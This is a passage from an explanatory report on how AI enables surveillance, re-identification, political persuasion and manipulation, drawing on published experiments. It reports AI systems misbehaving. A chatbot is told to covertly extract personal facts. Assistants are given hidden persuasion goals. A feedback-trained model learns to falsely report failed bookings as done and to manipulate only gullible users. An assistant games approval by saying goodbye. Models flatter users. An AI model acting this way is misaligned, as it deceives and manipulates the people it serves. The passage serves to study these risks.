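Much of this linking depends on a model's ability to guess facts that a person never stated. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero et al., 2023) was the first paper to measure this ability thoroughly. In one of its examples, a person mentions waiting at a bad intersection to make a "hook turn", an unusual manoeuvre that drivers make in Melbourne. From that comment, GPT-4, then the leading model, inferred that the writer lived there.

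"Beyond Memorization: Violating Privacy via Inference with Large Language Models" tested how well nine models could infer personal attributes from 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users. The researchers first recorded what they could work out from the comments about eight attributes, including age, income and place of birth. They kept the 1,066 answers they were fairly sure of and compared them with the models' guesses. GPT-4's first guess matched theirs 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Its guesses matched most often on sex (97.8%) and least often on income (62.5%). The researchers estimated that the model did this at a hundredth of the cost of human labour and 240 times as fast.

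These figures measure agreement with careful human readers, who could have been wrong, and the comments came from forums where people were likely to reveal such things. But the models are three years old, and newer ones may do better. The experiment also gave early evidence that masking often fails. After software had removed every place name it could find, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

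A chatbot can also draw out personal facts by asking questions. Staab and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to be a pleasant conversation partner while secretly trying to learn the user's age, sex and place of residence. Other copies of GPT-4 played the users, with instructions not to reveal these facts. Across 224 conversations, the chatbot's guesses were right 59.2% of the time. Human users might be more or less guarded than the simulated ones, but the result suggests that a chatbot's owner could collect personal facts without openly asking for them.

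### Reading emotions and thoughts from sensors

Inference from writing works because people reveal so much about themselves in what they write. Claims that cameras and other sensors can read emotions or thoughts directly have much weaker support. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of research on faces by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, found that people tend to scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but only around 30% of the time. They also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. Software could therefore recognise every scowl and still be poor at detecting anger. A faster pulse is also ambiguous, since it can come from fear, excitement or climbing stairs.

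Brain recordings can reveal more, but under conditions very different from surveillance on a street. In 2023 Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin used a brain scanner and a language model to recover the gist of stories that people were hearing or imagining. Each participant first spent about 16 hours in the scanner. A decoder trained on one person barely worked on another, and participants could defeat it by thinking about something else. Tang and a colleague later reduced the training for a new person to about an hour, so long preparation may not remain necessary. But the method still requires a large scanner and a cooperative person lying still inside it.

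None of this suggests that a government can identify disloyal people by filming a crowd. It could learn more from what those people have posted online. An inaccurate emotion detector can still do harm if officials trust its results, because a person it wrongly marks as hostile has no easy way to prove otherwise.

### What it costs to examine a million people

If an agency had a 15,000-word file on each of a million people, and an analyst needed an hour to read each file, reading them all would take 500 working years of 2,000 hours each. At $50 an hour, this would cost $50 million.

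Companies charge for language models by the token, a fragment of a word, and a 15,000-word file is about 20,000 tokens. The million files therefore contain about 20 billion tokens, which a model could read for $40,000 at an assumed price of $2 per million tokens. Writing short conclusions might add a few thousand dollars. Even at ten times the price, the total would be far less than the cost of the analysts.

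Identifying an unnamed person costs more because the agent has to search the web. Thees and colleagues measured a cost of $2.24 per search, so a million searches would cost $2.24 million. At 17 minutes per person, a thousand agents working at once would finish in about 12 days. That price wouldn't deter a national government, though it might make a small police force hesitate.

### Ranking people for attention

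Once the records are linked, an analyst can start with a characteristic and ask who has it. Just Security gives the example of asking which people in a dataset are likely to join a protest against ICE, the US immigration agency. An AI model then has to rank everyone in the dataset. If very few of them have the characteristic, most of the people it identifies will be wrong matches, even if the model is very accurate.

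Here is a second illustrative example. A government is looking for 1,000 people in a population of 100 million. Its system flags 99% of the people it is meant to find and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else:

| | People | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 1,000 | 99% | 990 |
| Everyone else | 99,999,000 | 0.1% | about 100,000 |

Only about one flagged person in a hundred is a real target. For even half of the flags to be correct, the system could wrongly flag at most about one innocent person in 100,000.

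Lermen and colleagues use a formula that shows the same effect. Let π be the share of people who have a true match. *TPR* is the share of those people whom the system matches correctly, and *FMR* is the share whom it matches to the wrong person. *FPIR* is the share of people without a true match for whom it names someone anyway. The share of its answers that are correct is then

Precision = (π × *TPR*) / (π × *TPR* + π × *FMR* + (1 − π) × *FPIR*).

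When π is tiny, the last term dominates unless *FPIR* is tiny too. An attacker can lower *FPIR* by answering only when very confident. Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, a version of their method could keep 90% of its answers correct, but it would then find only about 9% of the people who had a match.

That strategy works only if the model's confidence is a reliable guide to its accuracy. Wen and Li found that for six configurations with web search, 89% to 97% of the answers marked as high confidence were right. When one of those models ran without web search, the accuracy of its most confident answers fell from 99% to 55%. An agency would have to test its own system on people whose identities it knew. This is even harder when the agency is looking for future protesters or terrorists, because it has few confirmed cases to test against.

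Police who want to solve crimes would therefore have to check about 101,000 people to find 990 targets. At an hour each, that would take one officer about 50 working years. A second automatic test with the same error rates would leave about 980 targets and 100 innocent people, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Two models that analyze the same posts are likely to make some of the same mistakes, such as classifying a joke as a serious statement.

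A government that wants to frighten its opponents has less reason to check whether each flag is correct. If officers visit all 101,000 flagged people, they reach nearly every target, and everyone else learns that a careless post can bring the police to the door. The false alarms then help intimidate the public, and most of the harm they cause falls on the people flagged by mistake.

Errors can also go uncorrected in agencies with better intentions. Just Security points out that an analyst may expect more blame for ignoring a flag than for acting on a false one, and that people tend to trust a computer's output. A mistake could put someone on a watchlist that is almost impossible to challenge. The consequences are worse in war. *Mind the Gap* (2024) cites Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which the Israeli military used to select and track targets, as a precedent for error-prone predictions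 that lead to many civilian deaths.

### What American law covers

In the United States, a government agency can often buy records that it would need a warrant to demand. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location history. In June 2026, *Chatrie v. United States* extended this reasoning to much shorter periods. According to Just Security, agencies say *Carpenter* applies only when they compel a company to produce records, so they buy similar data from brokers without a court order. Civil liberties groups say these purchases violate the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches.

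The Defense Department's data purchases seem to be very large, although it has not revealed their extent. Just Security cites press reports that US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), the journalist Jason Koebler calls the use of surveillance contractors "a way to sidestep warrant requirements".

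Executive Order 12333, first issued in 1981, sets the main rules for what intelligence agencies do with information about Americans. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) explains that the rules apply once an agency has "collected" information, which generally means received it. The agency must then limit how long it keeps the information and who it shares it with. But these rules do not stop it from buying Americans' data in bulk. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* adds that the government treats Americans whose data is in such purchases as incidental, on the grounds that it was not deliberately seeking them.

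How the rules apply to a language model depends on how the agency uses it. If the agency connects the model to a database of purchased records, the records stay in the database, and the old rules about searching and deleting still make sense. If it trains the model further on those records, the information becomes part of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Guidance from the Director of National Intelligence in November 2024 requires agencies to follow the database rules in that case too. Feldman thinks this requirement is too strict, because nobody can look up or delete one person's record in a set of weights. Feldman also expects it to push agencies towards commercial models that they cannot inspect.

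Under the same guidance, acquiring a commercial model does not count as collecting the data it was trained on. Feldman finds this sensible, since a model mostly learns patterns and developers can reduce what it memorises. Wen and Li's results give some reason for doubt. If a model can name up to 28% of the people in a test without running a search, an agency that installs it gains some power to identify people that the rules on collection do not cover.

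### The objection that surveillance is old

Surveillance long predates AI, and privacy law exists to control it. This partly supports the view that safety researchers have little to add. During the Vietnam War, a US Army programme used about 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans who belonged to civil rights, anti-war and women's groups. Companies such as Palantir were combining location, financial and social media records for intelligence agencies long before language models existed.

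But the supply of agents used to limit surveillance. The Army's numbers come to about 67 files per agent, and at that rate files on 100 million people would have required 1.5 million agents. Most people were safe because nobody had time to look at them. Lermen and colleagues call this "practical obscurity", and argue that language models remove it mainly by lowering the cost, since a skilled investigator could have found the same clues. No legislature had to create this protection, so courts have no statute to enforce now that it is disappearing.

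The safeguard never protected well-known dissidents, whom the police would have followed anyway. Some of it remains, because an agency that cares about accuracy still needs people to check the flags. The change has been greatest for people who were never important enough to investigate.

How well the law protects people depends on where they live. European data protection law covers any data from which someone is reasonably likely to identify a person, so it covers more data as identification gets easier, but it does not apply when states act for national security. American rules depend more on how an agency obtained a record than on what the agency can learn from it. In 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate did not take it up.

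Technical researchers can still measure how well a given model identifies people, which legislators cannot do. Wen and Li want developers to test for this before releasing a model. Lermen and colleagues doubt that developers could then block the ability, because each step of the attack looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

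## How well conversational AI changes minds

An employer who learned that the nurse was organising a strike might want to talk her out of it, or turn her colleagues against the idea. Researchers have tested how well chatbots change people's minds, mostly on political questions, in experiments with more than 100,000 people. In a conversation of about ten minutes, the better models move people's stated opinions by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. There is much less evidence about how often such conversations happen outside experiments, or how persuasive a chatbot is when its purpose is hidden.

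### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can raise support for a higher minimum wage. They recruit 2,000 people and ask each of them to rate the policy from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign half to talk with a model instructed to argue for the policy. The other half, the control group, talk with a model about houseplants. Afterwards everyone rates the policy again. If the average rises from 45 to 55 in the persuasion group and from 45 to 47 in the control group, the effect is 8 points, because the other 2 points would probably have appeared anyway. Weeks or months later, the researchers ask again to see how much of the difference remains.

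Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference in, say, political interest can't explain the result. Everyone may have moved slightly, or a few people may have moved a long way, so an average shift of 8 points does not mean that 8% of people changed sides. The measured effect also depends on what the control group did, and would be larger if that group chatted about an unrelated topic, such as houseplants, than if it saw a good advert.

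### How large the effects are

The largest set of experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *Science*), tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted opinions by 11.8 points. A conversation with an earlier version of GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. One month after the conversations, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

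Opinions about presidential candidates are probably harder to move than opinions about obscure policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) tested AI persuasion during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and before a Massachusetts vote on psychedelic drugs. In the election experiments, people exchanged a few messages with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. This shifted their preferences more than video adverts usually do, and about a third of the effect lasted for over a month. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

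That comparison relied on adverts that other researchers had tested on other people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared the two directly. Their chatbots raised the share of Americans who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, while a short video by a human advocate raised it by 13.5. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), by the same three researchers and three others, had found that older Claude models did only about as well as campaign adverts. Better models may explain the change, but the newer chatbots also wrote more than twice as many words per conversation.

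Skilled humans have lost to the newer models too. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models beat them by 4.6 points. Many of the debaters returned after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place, and still lost by 4.1 points. Professional charity canvassers lost by 5.9 points. All of them typed to strangers, so the result may not apply to a friend, a doctor or a union organiser whom the listener already trusts.

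The same experiment has the longest follow-up, at five to ten months after the conversations. By then the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Together with the one-month results, this suggests that most of the effect disappears early and the rest fades slowly, though the two follow-ups involved different models and issues.

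### Whether people act on it

Because people can report a new opinion without acting on it, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026). A persuasive conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. In a contest with professional canvassers, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21p out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7p for the canvassers. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

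Chatbots can also influence shopping choices. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that 61% of participants chose a sponsored book when a chatbot promoted it, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. These are low-stakes decisions, and none of the experiments shows that a chatbot can get someone to change jobs or give up a strike.

Across the conditions of the petition experiments, the chatbots' effect on opinions had almost no correlation with their effect on behaviour. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who already did. Much of what the chatbots achieved was getting sympathisers to act, which campaigners value but which involves little change of mind.

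### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The *Science* experiments used many different models and instructions, which let Hackenburg and colleagues compare several possible causes.

*Model scale* had a modest effect on persuasion. Using ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same scale differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had post-trained them differently.

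*Training for persuasion* helped more, at least for openly available models. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the most promising. This added 2.3 points on average and raised a small version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial model. The method added well under a point to commercial models, but it could still let a group without access to one build a fairly persuasive chatbot cheaply.

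When the researchers told models to supply facts and evidence, the average effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told them only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. Some techniques from psychology, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

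The debating experiment tested this more directly by making the AI's replies shorter and slower. Without limits, the models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. The researchers then limited them to about 55 words per reply and added a delay of about 90 seconds, close to the debaters' own length and speed. The number of claims fell to about 12, and the AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Because length, speed and the number of claims all changed together, the experiment can't show which of them was responsible. Instructions to give more information also don't always help. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, such instructions reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17 percentage points to 13.

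The most troubling result is that the methods that made models more persuasive in the *Science* experiments also made their claims less accurate. David Rand, who worked on both of the large 2025 studies, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A model pushed to produce more and more claims may run out of good ones. In the debating experiment, people whose partners made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel lied to.

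### How much personal data adds

Personalisation made chatbots only slightly more persuasive in the *Science* experiments. This matters because surveillance would feed directly into manipulation if a detailed file on someone made a chatbot much more persuasive. The researchers tested three methods: putting each person's starting opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, training models on conversations labelled with these and nine demographic and political facts, and giving the same data to the reward model. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point, compared with a total effect of around 10 points.

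Other experiments have had mixed results on whether tailoring helps at all. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored political messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested appeals for donations, and personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, messages written for a different sort of person from the recipient did worse than generic ones. An inaccurate profile can therefore be worse than none, which is a risk when profiles are inferred automatically. By contrast, a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles had significantly more influence.

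Tailoring can only work to the extent that people respond differently to the same message. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* describes this assumption as disputed. If a good argument for a policy moves most people by a similar amount, choosing a different argument for each person gains little. A chatbot can also ask people what they think and respond to their answers, so personal data collected beforehand may add little to what it learns from the conversation.

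This evidence weakens the argument, made in one of the 2023 forum posts, that personal data makes people much easier to deceive. It does not settle the matter, because nine demographic facts reveal much less about a person than ten years of private messages would. The experiments also tested only what to say to people, not whom to approach. Since the petition appeals worked mainly on existing supporters, an organisation that could identify supporters from their records could spend its whole budget on them, even if its chatbot used the same words with everyone. On present evidence, surveillance probably helps persuaders more by identifying receptive people than by tailoring messages to them.

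### From the laboratory to a population

A rough estimate of the effect on a whole population multiplies three numbers:

Population shift = effect of a conversation × share of people reached × share of the effect that lasts.

If a conversation moves people by 8 points, reaches 5% of voters and keeps 40% of its effect, the average voter moves by 8 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.16 points. The table changes one number at a time.

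| Assumption changed | Calculation | Population shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 × 5% × 40% | 0.16 |
| Personalisation adds 0.43 points | 8.43 × 5% × 40% | 0.17 |
| A stronger model moves people by 13 points | 13 × 5% × 40% | 0.26 |
| Only 15% of the effect lasts | 8 × 5% × 15% | 0.06 |
| The conversations reach 0.5% of voters | 8 × 0.5% × 40% | 0.016 |
| The conversations reach 50% of voters | 8 × 50% × 40% | 1.6 |

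Doubling any of the three numbers doubles the result, so the least certain one matters most. Most of the effects measured in these experiments are within a factor of about three of each other. Persistence ranges from about 15% after most of a year to 57% after five weeks, in the 2025 study that compared chatbots with adverts. Reach is the least certain, and could be anything from a fraction of 1% to most of the population.

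The estimate also leaves out competition. If a rival campaign reaches 4% of voters with an equally persuasive chatbot, it moves the average voter 0.13 points the other way, leaving a net shift of 0.03 points. A shift on an opinion scale also may not change how someone votes. Even if each point did equal 1% of the vote, 0.16 points would mean 16,000 people in an electorate of 10 million, which could decide a very close election but few others.

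Sceptics have good reason to doubt that persuasive chatbots would reach many voters. These experiments pay participants to stay and read, whereas campaigns spend much of their money getting voters to notice a message. Chen and colleagues included that cost in 2025 and estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot, compared with $100 by ordinary campaigning. The saving is not dramatic, and they thought ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand. Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with Claude in September 2026 found that about 0.5% involved elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. These are shares of conversations, so the share of people who ever raise the subject must be higher.

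### Persuasion that nobody asked for

A company that runs a chatbot already has its users' attention, so it could instruct the model to slip an argument into conversations about something else. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this by building their own chatbot and paying 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, one group's assistant received secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used the normal assistant for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

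The covert arguments shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The difference in support for a $1,500 monthly payment was 1 percentage point with the covert arguments, which could easily be chance, and 21 points with the open conversation.

This was partly because the assistant had few opportunities to raise basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to the app. But low reach cannot explain most of the gap, because the secret instructions raised the share of people who saw at least one argument about it by 51 percentage points. If those people's views had shifted as much as people's did after an open conversation,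 the average shift would have been about 0.18, five times what Velez and colleagues found. A passing mention has a weak effect, with a median of 54 words on the subject compared with 212 in the open conversation, and much of that effect may have faded before the final survey. The population estimate must therefore count people as "reached" only if they had a sustained conversation on the subject, not if they merely used a chatbot whose owner has an agenda.

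The covert group rated the assistant as more biased and more intent on persuading them, so the persuasion was not completely hidden. They were also less willing to recommend it. A company could push harder, but it would risk losing customers and being caught by outsiders who compare the chatbot's answers over time. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* points to another obstacle in its title. However, the experiment may understate what a company could do, because the researchers changed only the assistant's instructions and tested one policy. A company could also train a model to persuade, and whoever controls a popular chatbot could tilt its answers on hundreds of policies.

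### What repeated use might change

People who worry about these systems often have in mind a companion someone talks to every day for years. A simple model shows why this could matter. Suppose that a person has one persuasive conversation a month, that each adds 8 points, and that 40% of the accumulated effect survives each month. Just before each new conversation, the remaining shift approaches

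8 × 0.4 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 5.3 points,

compared with 3.2 points a month after a single conversation. With 5% of voters reached, the population shift rises from 0.16 to 0.27. With weekly conversations and the same rate of fading, the model predicts a lasting shift of about 31 points per person and 1.6 for the population. No experiment has produced anything like that, and the assumption that the tenth conversation adds as much as the first is probably wrong.

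The limited direct evidence suggests that persuasive effects do not build up steadily. In the basic income experiment, weekly surveys showed no growth in the effect. The third of participants with the most natural openings for the subject encountered 2.4 times as many covert arguments as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. These arguments were brief mentions over eight weeks, so the result provides little evidence about long conversations with a trusted companion over several years.

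Repeated conversations may matter more for the trust they build. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship advice with a model for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. How close they felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated contact than on whether it used personal information. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with 407 people on an unfamiliar problem, suggests that users are more willing to follow an AI assistant than an expert, even when its advice isn't tailored to them. A company could therefore gain a user's trust without any personal information about them. Neither experiment measured what a company could do with that trust over months.

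The sceptics have the stronger case about elections in the next few years. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, expects AI to change few results soon and worries more about a slow loss of trust in institutions. But people are using chatbots for more parts of their lives, and companies have already released stronger models than the ones in these experiments. If more people start asking chatbots how to vote, the large effects measured in open conversations will become more relevant than the small effects measured in covert ones.

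### Argument or manipulation

Most of these experiments measure persuasion without separating good reasons from tricks. Google DeepMind tried to measure the tricks as well. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Gemini 3 Pro. They define manipulation much as the opening section did, as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, and they distinguish two measurements:

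- *Efficacy* is how far people's beliefs and actions change, compared with a control group.
- *Propensity* is how often the model uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work.

Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investments or a choice between two food supplements. One group talked with a model that had a hidden goal and was instructed to use manipulative tactics. Another group talked with a model that had the same hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive anyone. The control group read cards with one-sided arguments, so the study measures the effect of conversation beyond that of reading one-sided material.

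To measure propensity, the researchers had a language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other model. In the policy studies, both models changed more minds than the cards did, but their efficacy did not differ significantly. The instructions to manipulate increased efficacy on one of four measures in finance, and they made people more likely to reverse their preference between supplements. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of belief, perhaps because the model used them when someone was already resisting.

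So the eight tactics seem to explain little of chatbots' influence on political opinions, and most of that influence probably comes from what looks like argument. Chatbots' persuasiveness can also be beneficial. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford sees the power of facts and evidence as good news, but acknowledges the fear that rival camps will compete to supply chatbots with facts that suit them, including invented ones.

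The list of tactics omits some forms of manipulation. It has no separate entry for invented statistics, which deceive readers as surely as false promises do. Some of the change in the *Science* experiments must have come from false claims that people believed, though nobody has measured how much. A stream of true but one-sided claims is harder to classify. Each claim may be a fair reason to change one's mind, but someone who receives 300 words within a second of every reply has little chance to check them or think of objections.

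Hidden goals raise a similar difficulty. Akbulut and colleagues say that rational persuasion relies on transparent goals. Even their better-behaved model failed by that standard, because it hid which side it was on. The voters in the election experiments knew the AI's goal and could allow for it, but a shopper who never learns that a publisher paid for an AI's book recommendation can't do the same, even if the AI's reasons for buying the book are accurate.

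## How training for engagement or approval can produce manipulation

In most of those experiments, somebody told the chatbot which opinion or product to promote. A system can also learn to manipulate people without being told to, if its training rewards whatever keeps them using it or wins their approval. Consumer software routinely uses this process. A video feed, for example, shows someone a clip, records how long they watch, and adjusts its next choice to keep them watching longer. Surveillance and influence then form a feedback loop, because the system uses what it records to determine which attempts at influence succeeded.

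### When changing the user pays

The loop becomes worrying when the system's choices change the person it is measuring. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of this situation. In a simplified version, one equation describes how the person changes:

θ(t + 1) = f(θ(t), a(t))

Here θ(t) is the person's state of mind at session t, including their tastes, beliefs and moods. The action a(t) is what the system shows them, and f is the rule by which it changes them. Over H sessions, the system tries to maximise the sum

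r(θ(0), a(0)) + r(θ(1), a(1)) + … + r(θ(H − 1), a(H − 1)),

where the reward r is whatever the company measures, such as minutes watched. The sum includes no charge for altering θ. The system can therefore raise it by finding content the person already likes, or by turning them into someone who responds more strongly.

Suppose a news app can show ordinary reporting (content A) or furious commentary about one political enemy (content B). A earns a reward of 0.5 per session. B earns 0.4 the first time, because the user finds it unpleasant, but 0.8 in every later session, because it has changed what the user wants. Over ten sessions, A earns 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 and B earns 0.4 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.6. A learner that considers only the next session chooses A, but one that plans for two or more sessions chooses B, which is already ahead by 1.2 to 1.0 after the second. By the user's original tastes, however,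 ten sessions of B are worth only 4.0, compared with 5.0 for A.

Whether B counts as manipulation depends on how it changed the user, which can't be determined from the arithmetic. Piano lessons might produce the same numbers if the first lesson is dull and the later ones are a pleasure because the pupil has changed. Carroll and colleagues likewise say that the influence in their own examples can look welcome when the same mathematics is paired with a different story.

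### Why short-sighted systems are not always safe

A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options, records the reward and shifts towards whichever option has produced the best rewards. In its standard form it treats each choice as separate, so it gives an option no credit for making later sessions more rewarding. Long-horizon reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise reward over many steps, does give that credit. A company that replaces a bandit with a long-horizon learner can therefore create an incentive for the system to change its users, even if the company still measures exactly the same thing.

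Carroll and colleagues proved a version of this for simple cases in which a person can change once and never change back. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change, every optimal strategy over a long enough horizon changes the person.

Short-sighted systems can also learn to influence users in harmful ways. If the bandit in the news app happens to try B a second time, it records 0.8, which raises B's average to 0.6, above A's. The bandit then settles on B without having planned anything. Some kinds of harmful influence score well only over a short horizon. Clickbait, for example, gets a click today but reduces the user's trust later, and avoiding it was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

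An incentive that a learner can't act on may also reappear when engineers change how they train it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. In simple tests, ordinary short-sighted learners mostly did not take the second route. The researchers then trained several learners at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. This often selected learners that took the second route, although no single learner looked ahead. A company that tries several recommenders for a month and keeps the most engaging one selects in a similar way.

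### Experiments with simulated users

Researchers have mostly studied these incentives in simulations, where they can see a user's preferences directly. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a standard learning algorithm learned to shift simulated users' tastes in media. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared short-sighted and long-horizon recommenders on engagement and on how well the same content matched users' initial preferences.

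| Recommender | Engagement | Score by starting preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long horizon, with a penalty for shifting users | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-horizon system got more engagement by moving users towards one narrow set of tastes, and served them content they would originally have found almost worthless. The short-sighted system moved them in the same direction, but less far. The penalty largely solved the problem, but reduced engagement by about 30%.

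Carroll and colleagues designed this world so that users with certain tastes were more predictable and therefore more profitable. The experiment shows that a learner will exploit such an opportunity when one exists, but not how often real feeds offer one. The penalty is also crude, since it discourages both harmful changes and those that come from learning something.

Language models can learn to manipulate users from approval alone. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) further trained a small model, which its developer had already trained to be safe, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked the model to book travel, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another,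 users talked to the model as a therapist about urges such as taking drugs, and it learned to encourage those urges. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the model did not need long-term planning to learn these behaviors.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users gullible, meaning that those users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to use profiles describing users' character to choose whom to manipulate. It gave the gullible users harmful encouragement and everyone else ordinary advice.

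Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. When a second model removed conversations it judged harmful, the first stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of travelling. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, which means excessive agreement or flattery, often failed to distinguish the manipulative models from the original. This makes sense if a model misbehaves with only a few people, because an average over all users will hide it.

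All the users were language models, and the researchers considered the feedback in one of the settings unrealistic. A later simulation, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), also used language models in place of people, but it covered competition for an audience. Training that raised social media engagement by 7.5% also raised disinformation by 188.6%, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

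### What real users reward

Meta has tested this kind of training on users of its assistant, who can put a heart on a reply and do so for about one message in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict these hearts, then trained versions of the assistant partly on its predictions. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the most strongly trained assistant got 28% more hearts than the version trained without the predictions, but its helpfulness score fell by about 16%.

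The assistant also learned to say goodbye when users were not ending the conversation, because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. This exploit is fairly harmless. It would tend to shorten conversations, so the assistant would probably have learned a different one if Meta had rewarded time spent instead. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where approval is perhaps the least reliable sign that a conversation helped the user.

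Approval is a poor guide to the quality of an answer because people like agreement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In one of its experiments, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a more critical model. After eight rounds of conversation, those who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did, and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more, rated its answers 9% higher and were more willing to use it again.

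The experiment measured intentions right after a single conversation, so nobody knows how many participants later refused to apologize. Users also cannot be relied on to correct for the flattery. According to Fortune (2026), participants rated the sycophantic and critical answers as about equally objective.

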